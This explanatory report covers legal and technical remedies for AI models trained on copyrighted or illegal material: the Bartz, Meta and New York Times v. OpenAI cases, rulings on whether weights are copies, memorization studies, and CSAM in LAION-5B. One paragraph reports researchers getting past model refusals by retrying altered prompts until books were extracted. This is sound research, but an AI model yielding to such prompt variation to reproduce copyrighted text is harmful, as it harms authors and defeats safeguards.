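According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website in September 2026, claimants who disagreed about how to divide the money for a book had 60 days to send documents. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026), a notice on a site that follows these lawsuits, reports that the first payments were due by November 15. PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026) reports an October complaint that the dispute process was confusing, faulty and tilted toward publishers. The process matters particularly to textbook authors because the standard split between author and publisher is not available for educational books, and their shares depend on their contracts.

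Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms the judge left out of the fees have appealed, but their appeal concerns only who gets paid for the legal work. The settlement ended the authors' case before the appeals court could review Alsup's rulings on training and on the pirated library, so neither ruling is binding law.

Some authors who left the settlement, including the journalist John Carreyrou, are suing on their own. They and Anthropic will try private mediation by June 14, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026). The authors can still ask for up to $150,000 a work, but they have to prove their case, and a judge who agreed with Chhabria could find the downloads lawful. If the owners of all 1,802 withdrawn works sued and won the maximum, Anthropic would owe about $270 million more.

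The 13 authors in the Meta case have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Their claim that Meta distributed pirated books as well as copying them is still before him. Meta downloaded the books by *torrenting*, in which each user fetches pieces of a file from many others and normally sends pieces back. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* reports Meta's answer that any uploading was part of a fair use, because torrenting was the more efficient way to get the data and, for Anna's Archive, the only way to get it in bulk.

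On October 19, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered Meta to identify the people who decided to copy LibGen and Anna's Archive and to use torrenting to do it. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that it has since deleted.

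## The New York Times' request to destroy OpenAI's models

When it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, The New York Times (2023) requested damages, a permanent ban on infringement, and the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times ...". It kept the request for destruction in its draft *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), which it submitted in June. The Anthropic settlement did not provide for deleting models, so an author who wanted them deleted had to ask a judge to add that to the settlement.

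No judge has decided whether to grant the request. In September 2026 the Times, four other news groups, OpenAI and Microsoft all asked Judge Stein to settle the main questions without a trial, and he had not ruled by late November. In *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, Axios expected him to decide within months whether the case, or key parts of it, should go to trial in 2027.

### What section 503(b) allows

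The request relies on section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act. At the end of a case, a judge may order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of copies made or used in violation of the owner's rights, and of equipment that can reproduce them, such as plates, molds, master recordings and film negatives. The law professor João Marinotti, writing in Local News Matters, gives the example of counterfeit vinyl records. A court can order the destruction of both the records and the master disks, because nobody has a lawful use for either.

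The judge does not have to order destruction. When Congress was preparing the law in 1976, a House committee explained that a judge could avoid needless waste by having the objects sold or handed to the plaintiff instead.

A model might count as a copy or as equipment for making copies. The Act defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in a form that people can perceive or reproduce, directly or with a machine. If a computer can extract an article from a model's weights, the drive that stores those weights arguably fits this definition. A model that can output the article also resembles a master disk, though the model has other uses.

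The Times argues mainly that the models are copies because they have memorized many of its articles and therefore "embody" them. Its complaint shows GPT-4 reproducing long passages from a 2019 investigation of taxi loans, and ChatGPT supplying the opening of "Snow Fall", an article about an avalanche, to a user who complained about the paywall. Another user got much of a restaurant review by repeatedly asking for the next sentence. OpenAI says the Times manipulated prompts to force such results. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Copyright Plaintiffs Demo AI Technology for NY Judge* (2025), OpenAI told Stein that its models do not store data but internalize statistical relationships.

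The training sets are a simpler matter because they contain the articles themselves. According to PPC Land's (2026) summary of the publishers' brief, one of them is a collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007. OpenAI obtained it under a license that allowed only noncommercial linguistic education, research and technology development. If Stein finds that OpenAI broke the license, he could treat that collection as an unlawful copy even if he decides that training on lawfully acquired articles was fair use.

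### Opposite answers in London and Munich

In November 2025, an English court and a German court, ruling a week apart, disagreed on whether a model is a copy.

The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on photographs from Getty's websites. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It relied instead on a British rule against importing an "infringing copy", and argued that the model was one because making it had involved copying photographs. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Justice Joanna Smith accepted that the rule could cover intangible things such as a file of weights. But she held that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy, because it does not store the photographs it was trained on. Getty received permission to appeal on this point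 that December.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich court considered the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had produced largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that the weights therefore contained reproductions of them. It did not matter that the text was spread across the weights as probabilities, because EU law covers reproduction in any form. The court also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because it allows copying for analysis but not the lasting storage of a work in a model. The judgment was open to appeal.

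The EU's Court of Justice can settle the question for German judges. In 2025 a Hungarian court hearing a dispute between the publisher Like Company and Google asked it whether training a chatbot on a publisher's articles counts as reproducing them.

A court could accept both November rulings by treating a model as a copy of only the works it has memorized. Getty's argument did not depend on the model storing its photographs, whereas GEMA could show that the model reproduced the lyrics. The US Copyright Office came close to this view in a May 2025 report, in which the answer depends on whether a model has retained substantial protected expression from the work in question.

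Stein does not have to follow any of these authorities. If he adopts the work-by-work approach, GPT-4 could be an unlawful copy of "Snow Fall" without being a copy of most of the six million other articles the Times has listed. He would then have to decide whether a few memorized articles justify destroying the whole model.

### How much text comes out of the models

Researchers' measurements of memorization vary widely, partly because they tested different models in different ways. The highest figures are for famous books. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of the first *Harry Potter* novel, and later got the model to write out nearly the whole book from only the first line of chapter one.

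Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked each to continue it. When a model refused, they tried many slightly altered versions of the request until one worked. They then kept asking the model to go on, and counted only long blocks of text that closely matched the original. Without altered requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 percent of the first *Harry Potter* novel and Grok 3 produced 70.3 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed altered requests, and then produced up to 95.8 percent of a book. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after 4 percent.

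The low figure for GPT-4.1 is hard to interpret. A model that refuses to continue may still have memorized the rest of the book.

News articles have produced much lower figures. The table shows the tests that OpenAI describes in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

| Who ran the test | What they tested | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million real ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim passages |
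| OpenAI's expert | More than 68,000 answers to prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | None |
| OpenAI's expert | More than 9,400 prompts designed to force out 19 articles | On average, 2.3 percent of the articles' text |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | More than 250 million prompts, some to nonpublic models and with settings unavailable in ChatGPT | Text from fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles, and on average under 4.4 percent of each of those |

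The conversations show what ordinary users receive after OpenAI has trained its models to refuse such requests and added filters. They are good evidence about whether ChatGPT replaces old articles, but weak evidence about what the weights contain. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more records from before it installed a filter. PPC Land reports that the two sides' experts initially identified 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations. Even a rate of 24 cases in 20 million conversations would still mean 1,200 cases in a billion.

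The forced tests are more relevant to the legal question. If the upper limit of 2.6 percent applied to the Times' six million articles, the models would have retained something from about 157,000 of them. But 4.4 percent of a 1,000-word article is only 44 words. The test results also come from OpenAI's descriptions of its opponents' experiments, and much of the publishers' own evidence is redacted.

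OpenAI compares the 4.4 percent with the 16 percent of a book that experts extracted from Google Books, whose search results show short snippets. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the service was fair use, including the complete copies of millions of books that Google had made and kept. The comparison supports OpenAI's fair use defense, but it doesn't show that a model is not a copy.

### Which copying was unlawful

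Section 503(b) applies only to objects connected with infringement, so if Stein decides that training was fair use, there would be little basis for destroying the models. The publishers have asked him to find OpenAI and Microsoft liable separately for several stages of copying, including acquiring articles, training, and the products' answers. PPC Land's account of their September brief does not mention a request for destruction at this point.

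OpenAI argues that it used the articles to teach models the patterns of language and facts about the world, and that nobody owns facts. It says it collected a broad range of web text and did not target news. It also points out that more than 95 percent of the Times articles in the case date from before its founding in 2015, and that the Times now has more revenue and subscribers than ever.

The publishers reply that the models, like their articles, serve to inform readers. They also say the defendants' own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to acquire general abilities, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). That admission would help the Times argue that the copying was unnecessary, but it would weaken the request for destruction, because if the articles contributed little to the models' general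 abilities, destroying the models would mostly destroy lawful work.

Both sides also expect to win on market harm. The publishers calculate that a million machine-written news articles of 500 words each would cost about $6,800, and argue that such articles can flood the market for news. Judge Chhabria endorsed this theory in the Meta case, although Meta won. OpenAI's expert compared the browsing of individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT did not reduce their visits to the publishers' sites.

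In September the US Department of Justice sided with OpenAI in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). The department argues that training and output are separate uses, so training a model does not become unlawful because the model occasionally repeats an article. In a footnote on remedies, it says that a court may order only what is necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief, and that a "tiny sliver" of unusual outputs would not justify stopping outputs in general or the training of models.

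This argument is persuasive if only the outputs infringe, because the court can then order OpenAI to prevent them. It is less persuasive if the training infringed, since the wrong would then extend to millions of articles. The footnote also offers little guidance on memorized text that stays in the weights but never reaches a user. The government is not a party to the case, and Stein can reject its arguments.

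Stein may not be able to decide everything at once, because the publishers have postponed their claims about OpenAI's outputs until the court rules on whether to penalize the company for its handling of evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of withholding evidence that could be key to the lawsuits.

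### The four-part test for an injunction

Even if the Times proves infringement, it will have to persuade the judge that destruction is an appropriate remedy. Judges would probably start with the test for injunctions from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). MercExchange had proved that eBay infringed its patent on a method of selling online, and an appeals court held that patent owners who win should almost always get an injunction. The Supreme Court disagreed and required the plaintiff to show four things:

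1. It has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Money and other ordinary legal remedies cannot adequately compensate for that injury.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favors an injunction.
4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

The Court said it had treated copyright the same way, citing *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), which the Times lost. In that case, the justices held that publishers had infringed freelance writers' copyrights by putting their articles in electronic databases. But they added that the articles did not necessarily have to be removed, because the parties or the courts could arrange payment instead. OpenAI could make nearly the same argument against the Times' request to destroy its models.

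The Times's argument is strongest on the first point. Readers who get their news from a chatbot may never form the habit of visiting a newspaper's site, and that loss is hard to measure. Kint (2026), who runs a publishers' trade group, argues in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it* that rising traffic for the company as a whole doesn't show that each use of its work was harmless. The Times would still have to connect its injury to the models' training, and OpenAI's evidence about traffic makes that harder.

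Money is a more plausible remedy when the wronged company already sells licenses. According to PPC Land, the Times has sued three AI companies while licensing its work to a fourth. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that more than 20 publications, including *The Atlantic* and *Vox*'s publisher, have become its partners. These deals suggest that a court could put a price on the articles, but they don't show that a publisher should have to sell to a company that copied its work first and refused its terms.

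The balance of hardships depends heavily on which model the court would destroy. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models each week, so destroying a current one would disrupt customers outside the dispute. OpenAI's investment deserves less weight, especially if it knowingly broke a license, because otherwise an infringer could protect itself by spending more.

The government warns that restricting training would harm the public interest by slowing research and weakening national security. Kint replies that copyright exists to sustain original work, including the journalism that AI companies want to use. Both claims may be right, but Kint also writes that the case "is not about stopping AI", which fits a demand for payment better than a demand to destroy the models.

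Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, has studied how judges use this test to refuse injunctions in copyright cases. One reason they refuse is that the infringing material can be a modest part of something larger. In *Abend v. MCA* (1988), an appeals court held that continued distribution of Alfred Hitchcock's film *Rear Window* infringed the copyright in the short story it was based on. The court refused to ban the film because much of its success came from the director and the stars, and because a ban would have deprived the public of a classic. The owner of the story could get money instead.

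The argument for refusing the request is stronger for GPT-4 than it was for *Rear Window*, because no single newspaper contributed as much to the model as the story did to the film. The argument is weaker if a judge considers all the works that OpenAI copied without permission together, but a judge deciding the Times' case probably would not, because the other owners' claims are separate. According to Hendrix, Samuelson has joined a brief in the Times' case that supports neither side.

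Marinotti states the rule more strictly: a court can order destruction only if it would not prevent lawful activities and if nothing else would stop the infringement. An order to destroy a general-purpose model could rarely meet either condition, and he thought it extremely unlikely that any court would order ChatGPT's destruction.

### Filters, unlearning, licenses and damages

The least disruptive alternative is to order OpenAI to stop its models from reproducing the publishers' articles. OpenAI already has filters, so the order would mainly need a way to check them. For example, the publishers' experts could run a fixed set of prompts every few months, and OpenAI could pay a set amount for each long passage its models reproduced.

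A filter would not be enough if Stein adopted the Munich court's reasoning, because a memorized article would remain an unlawful copy even if nobody could see it. OpenAI would then have to change the weights. It could use the forced tests to find the articles that the model had memorized, then try to make the model unlearn those specific articles. This is a much narrower task than removing everything the model learned from the Times. But existing unlearning methods have not matched retraining, and the removed articles may reappear. The model would also keep whatever general ability it had gained from the articles.

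The court could make OpenAI pay for that benefit. In patent cases since *eBay*, judges who refuse an injunction have sometimes set a continuing royalty for future use. A royalty for articles could be based on the prices in existing licenses between news publishers and AI companies, adjusted for the number of articles and the uses each license allows. The publishers would lose their right to refuse permission, an objection that also applies to a forced share in a model's income.

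The damages could be enormous, and they depend on an apparently minor question. The Times wants statutory damages for each article, and the publishers have asked Stein to rule that this is how the law counts. The alternative is to count each issue of the newspaper as one work. The Times has listed 6,030,928 articles from 1928 to 2024, a period in which a daily newspaper would publish about 35,400 issues. If every article and issue qualified, the totals would be:

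| Amount per work | Counting articles | Counting issues |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $4.5 billion | $27 million |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $905 billion | $5.3 billion |

The real totals would be lower. OpenAI disputes that it copied many of the articles. In September the Times asked for immediate judgment only on articles that closely match OpenAI's training data, and left the rest for a jury. These articles must share a run of 16 words with the training copy, and at least 80 percent of their three-word sequences must appear there. Even so, counting damages per article rather than per issue changes the total about 170-fold. At $750 an article, damages could hurt OpenAI far more than losing a model it no longer sells, while at $750 an issue they would be much less than the cost of training a leading model.

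If the training was unlawful, a reasonable order might combine damages with deletion of the publishers' articles from OpenAI's datasets, a ban on using them to train new models, and regular tests of its current models. OpenAI would keep some benefit from the articles but would have to pay for it. The case for destroying the models would become much stronger if OpenAI refused to comply, or if tests showed that a model could still reproduce thousands of articles after the company had tried to fix the problem.

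### When the models have already gone

The Times' draft complaint of June 2026 still mainly discusses GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and describes GPT-5 as a model that OpenAI was training or about to train. OpenAI had removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 and was offering GPT-5.2 by the end of that year. By the end of a trial in 2027 and the appeals after it, the models in the complaint would be even more out of date.

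Destroying GPT-4 now would prevent OpenAI from bringing it back and would delete any articles stored in its weights. ChatGPT's users would hardly notice. As with retraining, the company would keep the revenue, customers and know-how it gained from the model.

The request also covers "other LLM models", so it could extend to OpenAI's current products. The Times would have to show that each of them "incorporates" its articles. If "incorporates" means that a model has memorized the articles, the publishers' experts would have to repeat their tests on every new model, and each model might be obsolete before a court considered the results. If it means only that OpenAI used the articles in training, the Times could prove that from the company's records. But that reading would cover models that contain no recognizable trace of any article, and a judge would have more trouble calling those copies.

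Models that OpenAI derived from GPT-4 without training on the articles again are an even harder case. A model trained on GPT-4's answers could have learned from the Times indirectly. Section 503(b) would probably not cover that model unless it could reproduce protected text, because the statute covers copies and the means of making them, not every later benefit of infringement. Banning the use of old models to train new ones would address this better than destroying the old models after the new ones are trained.

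Destroying the datasets would probably be more useful than destroying a retired model, since OpenAI can use the datasets again. But other plaintiffs may need the data and the old weights as evidence, for example to test what GPT-4 memorized. The statute also allows "other reasonable disposition", so the judge could order OpenAI and Microsoft to give all their copies to an independent custodian, who would allow tests for the remaining lawsuits and then destroy the files. The order would have to name Microsoft because it runs the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and has its own license to OpenAI's technology.

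Destroying every model trained on Times articles would not stop a chatbot from summarizing new ones, because ChatGPT can fetch a web page while answering a question. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side. The foundation argued that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. OpenAI says its browsing tool extracts facts and limits how many words it takes from a source. If the foundation is right, an order restricting that tool could protect a newspaper's current business more than destroying a model would, since by OpenAI's count two-thirds of the Times articles in the case date from before 1981.

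## Child abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset

In December 2023, a Stanford researcher reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators, contained links to photographs of child sexual abuse. Developers had to delete the photographs because nobody may keep such material, but it was less clear what they should do about models already trained on them.

### 5.85 billion links

LAION, a German nonprofit that makes free tools for AI research, released LAION-5B in 2022. The dataset is a list of more than 5.85 billion entries, each giving the web address of a picture and the text that went with it. LAION took them from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and used software to keep the pairs in which the text matched the picture. LAION does not distribute the pictures, so developers who want to train on them download them from the original websites and end up with copies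 that LAION never had. Stability AI trained its popular image generator, Stable Diffusion, on parts of the dataset.

David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began looking into the dataset in September 2023 after a tip from someone else in the field, according to Fortune (2023). He could not simply open the pictures, because possessing them is a crime. He relied mainly on *hash matching*, in which a program computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of a picture and compares it with those of confirmed abuse images, kept in databases by child-protection organizations. A match identifies a picture without anyone having to view it.

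Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) reports many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, along with new candidates that outside organizations then verified. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* adds that the researchers did not view any of the abuse images. They reported the images' web addresses to child-protection organizations in the United States and Canada so that the websites would remove them.

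News reports gave different totals because they counted different things. Gizmodo reported 3,226 suspected instances, while Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported more than 1,000 images. The Axios figure corresponds to the 1,008 working links that Stanford classed as leading to abuse material or likely abuse material, about one in every 5.8 million dataset entries. The real number may have been higher, since matching finds only pictures that someone has already reported.

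### The withdrawal and the cleaned release

LAION took the dataset offline on December 19, 2023, and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspected material. It complained that it had learned of the findings from the press only a day before Stanford published them, and said it could have acted sooner with earlier notice. The complaint is fair, but LAION already knew its filters might have missed something. According to 404 Media, a researcher who had asked how LAION handled illegal data was told there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

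LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024, with about 5.5 billion entries. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had supplied more than 16 million fingerprints of known child abuse material. LAION compared these with fingerprints of the dataset's pictures that it had computed in 2023 for another purpose, so its staff did not have to open any links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had found. It also removed links to legal but private photographs of children that Human Rights Watch had reported.

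LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links probably no longer worked, but that bound covers only material its partners knew about in July 2024. LAION also concluded that automatic filters alone cannot keep such images out of a dataset of this size, and advised other developers to get fingerprint lists from child-protection organizations.

### Withdrawn datasets stay in use

Taking a dataset offline does not remove the copies people already have. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied two datasets that their makers withdrew in 2019 after critics objected to how they had gathered the data. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft dataset of about ten million web pictures of 100,000 people. DukeMTMC contained videos of people on Duke University's campus. The researchers read a sample of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives,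 and searched for copies.

| After the 2019 withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still available from two public archives | No copies found |
| Derived datasets that still offered the original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories offering models trained on it | 20 | None |
| Uses in 2020 papers, in a sample of one-fifth | 54 | 73 |

If the sample is representative, researchers used the two datasets about 270 and 365 times, respectively, in papers published in 2020, mostly through derivatives. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as minimums because they could not find every derivative.

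The makers of these datasets did little to discourage such use. Microsoft told a reporter only that "the research challenge is over", and replaced the dataset's website with filler text. This also removed the license, which allowed only noncommercial research. Of 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, three repeated that restriction and 18 offered the models under licenses that allowed commercial use. In an online discussion that Peng and colleagues quote, one person said nearly everyone assumes a dataset's license does not bind models trained on it, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

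Researchers still use MS-Celeb-1M seven years after it was withdrawn. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test for software that disguises faces in photographs. One of the test's four sources is a set of 5.8 million pictures derived from MS-Celeb-1M. The researchers acknowledge that nobody in the sources gave individual consent. They publish only a list of the selected files, so anyone running the test has to get the withdrawn pictures elsewhere. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports that leading computer-vision conferences now caution authors against using retracted data.

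LAION did better than Microsoft by saying why it had withdrawn the dataset and giving researchers a replacement. Publishing only links also helped, because a copy of the list can't be used to retrieve a picture that its host has taken down. But developers who had already downloaded the pictures still had them. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had illegal material unless they had taken extraordinary steps to avoid it.

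### The models already trained

Stanford's report recommended that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). About eight months later Runway, which had worked on Stable Diffusion with Stability AI, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. By then people had copied the model widely and trained many new versions from it, and Runway could not recall those copies.

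Nobody outside the companies can say how many of the 1,008 pictures were used to train Stable Diffusion. Its developers used only parts of the dataset and applied filters, and some links may have been dead when they downloaded the pictures. The Stanford researchers did not claim that these pictures explained what the models could produce. They were particularly concerned about pictures that appeared repeatedly in the dataset, since repetition could reinforce a particular victim's image in a model.

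### Why payment, a license or an acknowledgment cannot help

A novelist can make a developer's pirated copy of a book lawful by licensing it afterwards, but no one can do this for a photograph of child abuse. The victim could not consent as a child and cannot make possession legal by agreeing to it as an adult.

US law requires people who possess such images to pay the victims, but payment does not entitle them to keep anything. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a man had pleaded guilty to possessing abuse images, two of which showed the same victim. As an adult, she asked him for about $3.4 million for therapy and for earnings she had lost because she knew strangers were still sharing the pictures. Her losses would have been almost the same without him, since thousands of others had the pictures. The Supreme Court still held that he owed her a reasonable amount reflecting his part in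 the harm, though not the whole sum. The 100,000 pirated books raise the same problem, and the Court likewise refused to let each wrongdoer avoid liability because many others had also done wrong.

The reasoning in *Paroline* depends on the harm continuing. Each new copy or viewing wrongs the victim again, so a developer that stores the pictures adds to the harm even if it never meant to collect them. Innocence can reduce the developer's punishment, but it does not allow the developer to keep the pictures once it knows about them. By contrast, a careful buyer of textbooks with forged licenses might keep the benefit of those books.

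Use with acknowledgment also fails as a remedy. A developer can usefully disclose that its dataset contained abuse images and that it removed them, but it could not name the victims, just as it could not name patients whose records had leaked. No statement of regret could justify keeping the images for their value to the model.

The same law makes unlearning nearly impossible to carry out or check, because most methods and tests need the forget set, the data whose influence is to be removed. Eldan and Russinovich, for example, trained a copy of their model further on the Harry Potter books, and doing the same with abuse images would mean committing the crime again. The developer can lawfully keep fingerprints of the files, which can show which files went into training but can't remove their effect. The remaining option is to retrain on filtered data, which removes the images' influence without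 anyone handling them again.

### Whether so few pictures matter

The 1,008 links were 0.000017 percent of LAION-5B. Under Wilf-Townsend's test, this small share would weigh heavily against deleting a model trained on the dataset, because so few pictures can have added almost nothing to its value. But the victims, who are not asking for a share of that value, care about whether the model can reproduce their pictures and whether it can make new ones like them.

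An image model can reproduce a picture from its training data, but this is unlikely for any one picture. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 350,000 of the pictures that recurred most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and recovered only about 100 nearly exactly. That result is more reassuring about pictures that appeared once than about the repeated ones that worried the Stanford researchers.

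Axios noted that a small selection of abuse pictures may be enough for a model to create many new ones. A model may also be able to create them without training on any illegal pictures, because image generators can combine things they learned from separate, lawful pictures. As with CommonCanvas and Mickey Mouse, a model may therefore have the ability even if the abuse pictures were removed from its training data, so the ability doesn't prove that it trained on them.

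Developers thus have two separate grounds for withdrawing a model. If it can readily produce abuse images, its developer should withdraw it or make it safe, whatever it was trained on, much as Lee proposes for other dangerous models. If it was trained on abuse images but tests find no such ability, the case for withdrawal rests on the victims' interest and the limits of testing. Those reasons are enough to withdraw an old research model like Stable Diffusion 1.5, which newer models can replace. If hospitals or millions of customers rely on a model, a developer that discovers one abuse image in its training data could reasonably keep the service running under strict filters while it trains a replacement, provided it deletes the image and reports it immediately.

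### Filtering before training

If a developer removes a picture before training, the picture never affects any weights, so there is nothing to unlearn from the model, its copies or models derived from it. Checking fingerprints also takes much less computing than retraining.

Amazon has screened AI training data for child abuse material on the largest reported scale. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that in 2025 Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in data it had gathered for AI, and removed them before training. It reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports that year, most of them from Amazon, compared with 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. Amazon's count overstates the number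 of abuse images, because the company set its scanner to flag doubtful cases and says that many were false alarms.

Amazon's filtering protected its models but did little to help the children in the images. The company had obtained the data from outside sources and could not say where the images came from, so NCMEC could not trace them or have them taken down. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tip line, called the reports "inactionable". Other companies sent far fewer reports but included details that the police could use. A developer that records the source of each file when downloading it can both filter its data and help investigators. LAION's list of web addresses, despite its faults, made this possible.

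Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had also found and reported suspected material in training data. Meta and Anthropic said they scan for it, and Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. Fingerprints can only identify known pictures, so developers also need software that can recognize new ones. In November, OpenAI (2026) published documentation for such an image classifier, including guidance on building it into a child-safety system.

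Some people have proposed removing all pictures of children from training data so that a model never learns to draw them. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested this idea by asking models for a harmless substitute, pictures of a child wearing glasses. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, reports that the detection methods caught about 94 percent of the pictures of children. At that rate, if a dataset had 20 million such pictures, 1.2 million would remain.

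Models trained on the filtered data could still produce the test picture with modest extra effort. The researchers concluded that such filtering gives limited protection when a model's weights stay private, and none when they are public. Filtering also had side effects. For example, the filtered models drew noticeably older women when asked for a picture of a mother. Filtering out known abuse images is still worthwhile because it spares the victims a further use of those images, but developers also need to restrict what their models will produce.

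### What the law has required since 2025

Lawmakers have mostly regulated what AI systems can do and left the history of their training data to older laws on possession. An amendment to the EU's AI Act bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, providers may not sell systems in the EU without adequate safeguards to prevent this, and companies have until December 2, 2026, to comply. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the ban applies to providers only if such images are the system's intended purpose or a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.

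A general image generator with good safeguards can therefore stay on the market even if it was trained on LAION-5B. The ban is harder to apply to old models with public weights, because users can remove the safeguards and the original provider may no longer offer the model.

On June 23, 2026, EU negotiators also agreed on a revised criminal law, which still needed formal adoption. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026), every member country will have to make it a crime to design, adapt, distribute or supply AI systems built specifically to generate abuse material. The law would cover someone who adapts an old model for that purpose, but not the developer who published the original for general use.

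Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which became law in April 2026, creates a similar offense for image generators made for abuse. In late July the government's online text still marked that section as not yet in force. The government had explained that developers could not check whether their models produced abuse images, because creating even one during a test was a crime. Under the Act, ministers can now authorize suitable organizations to possess such generators to test them.

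Authorized testing could show whether a developer's safeguards work before release, and whether an older model is dangerous enough to withdraw.
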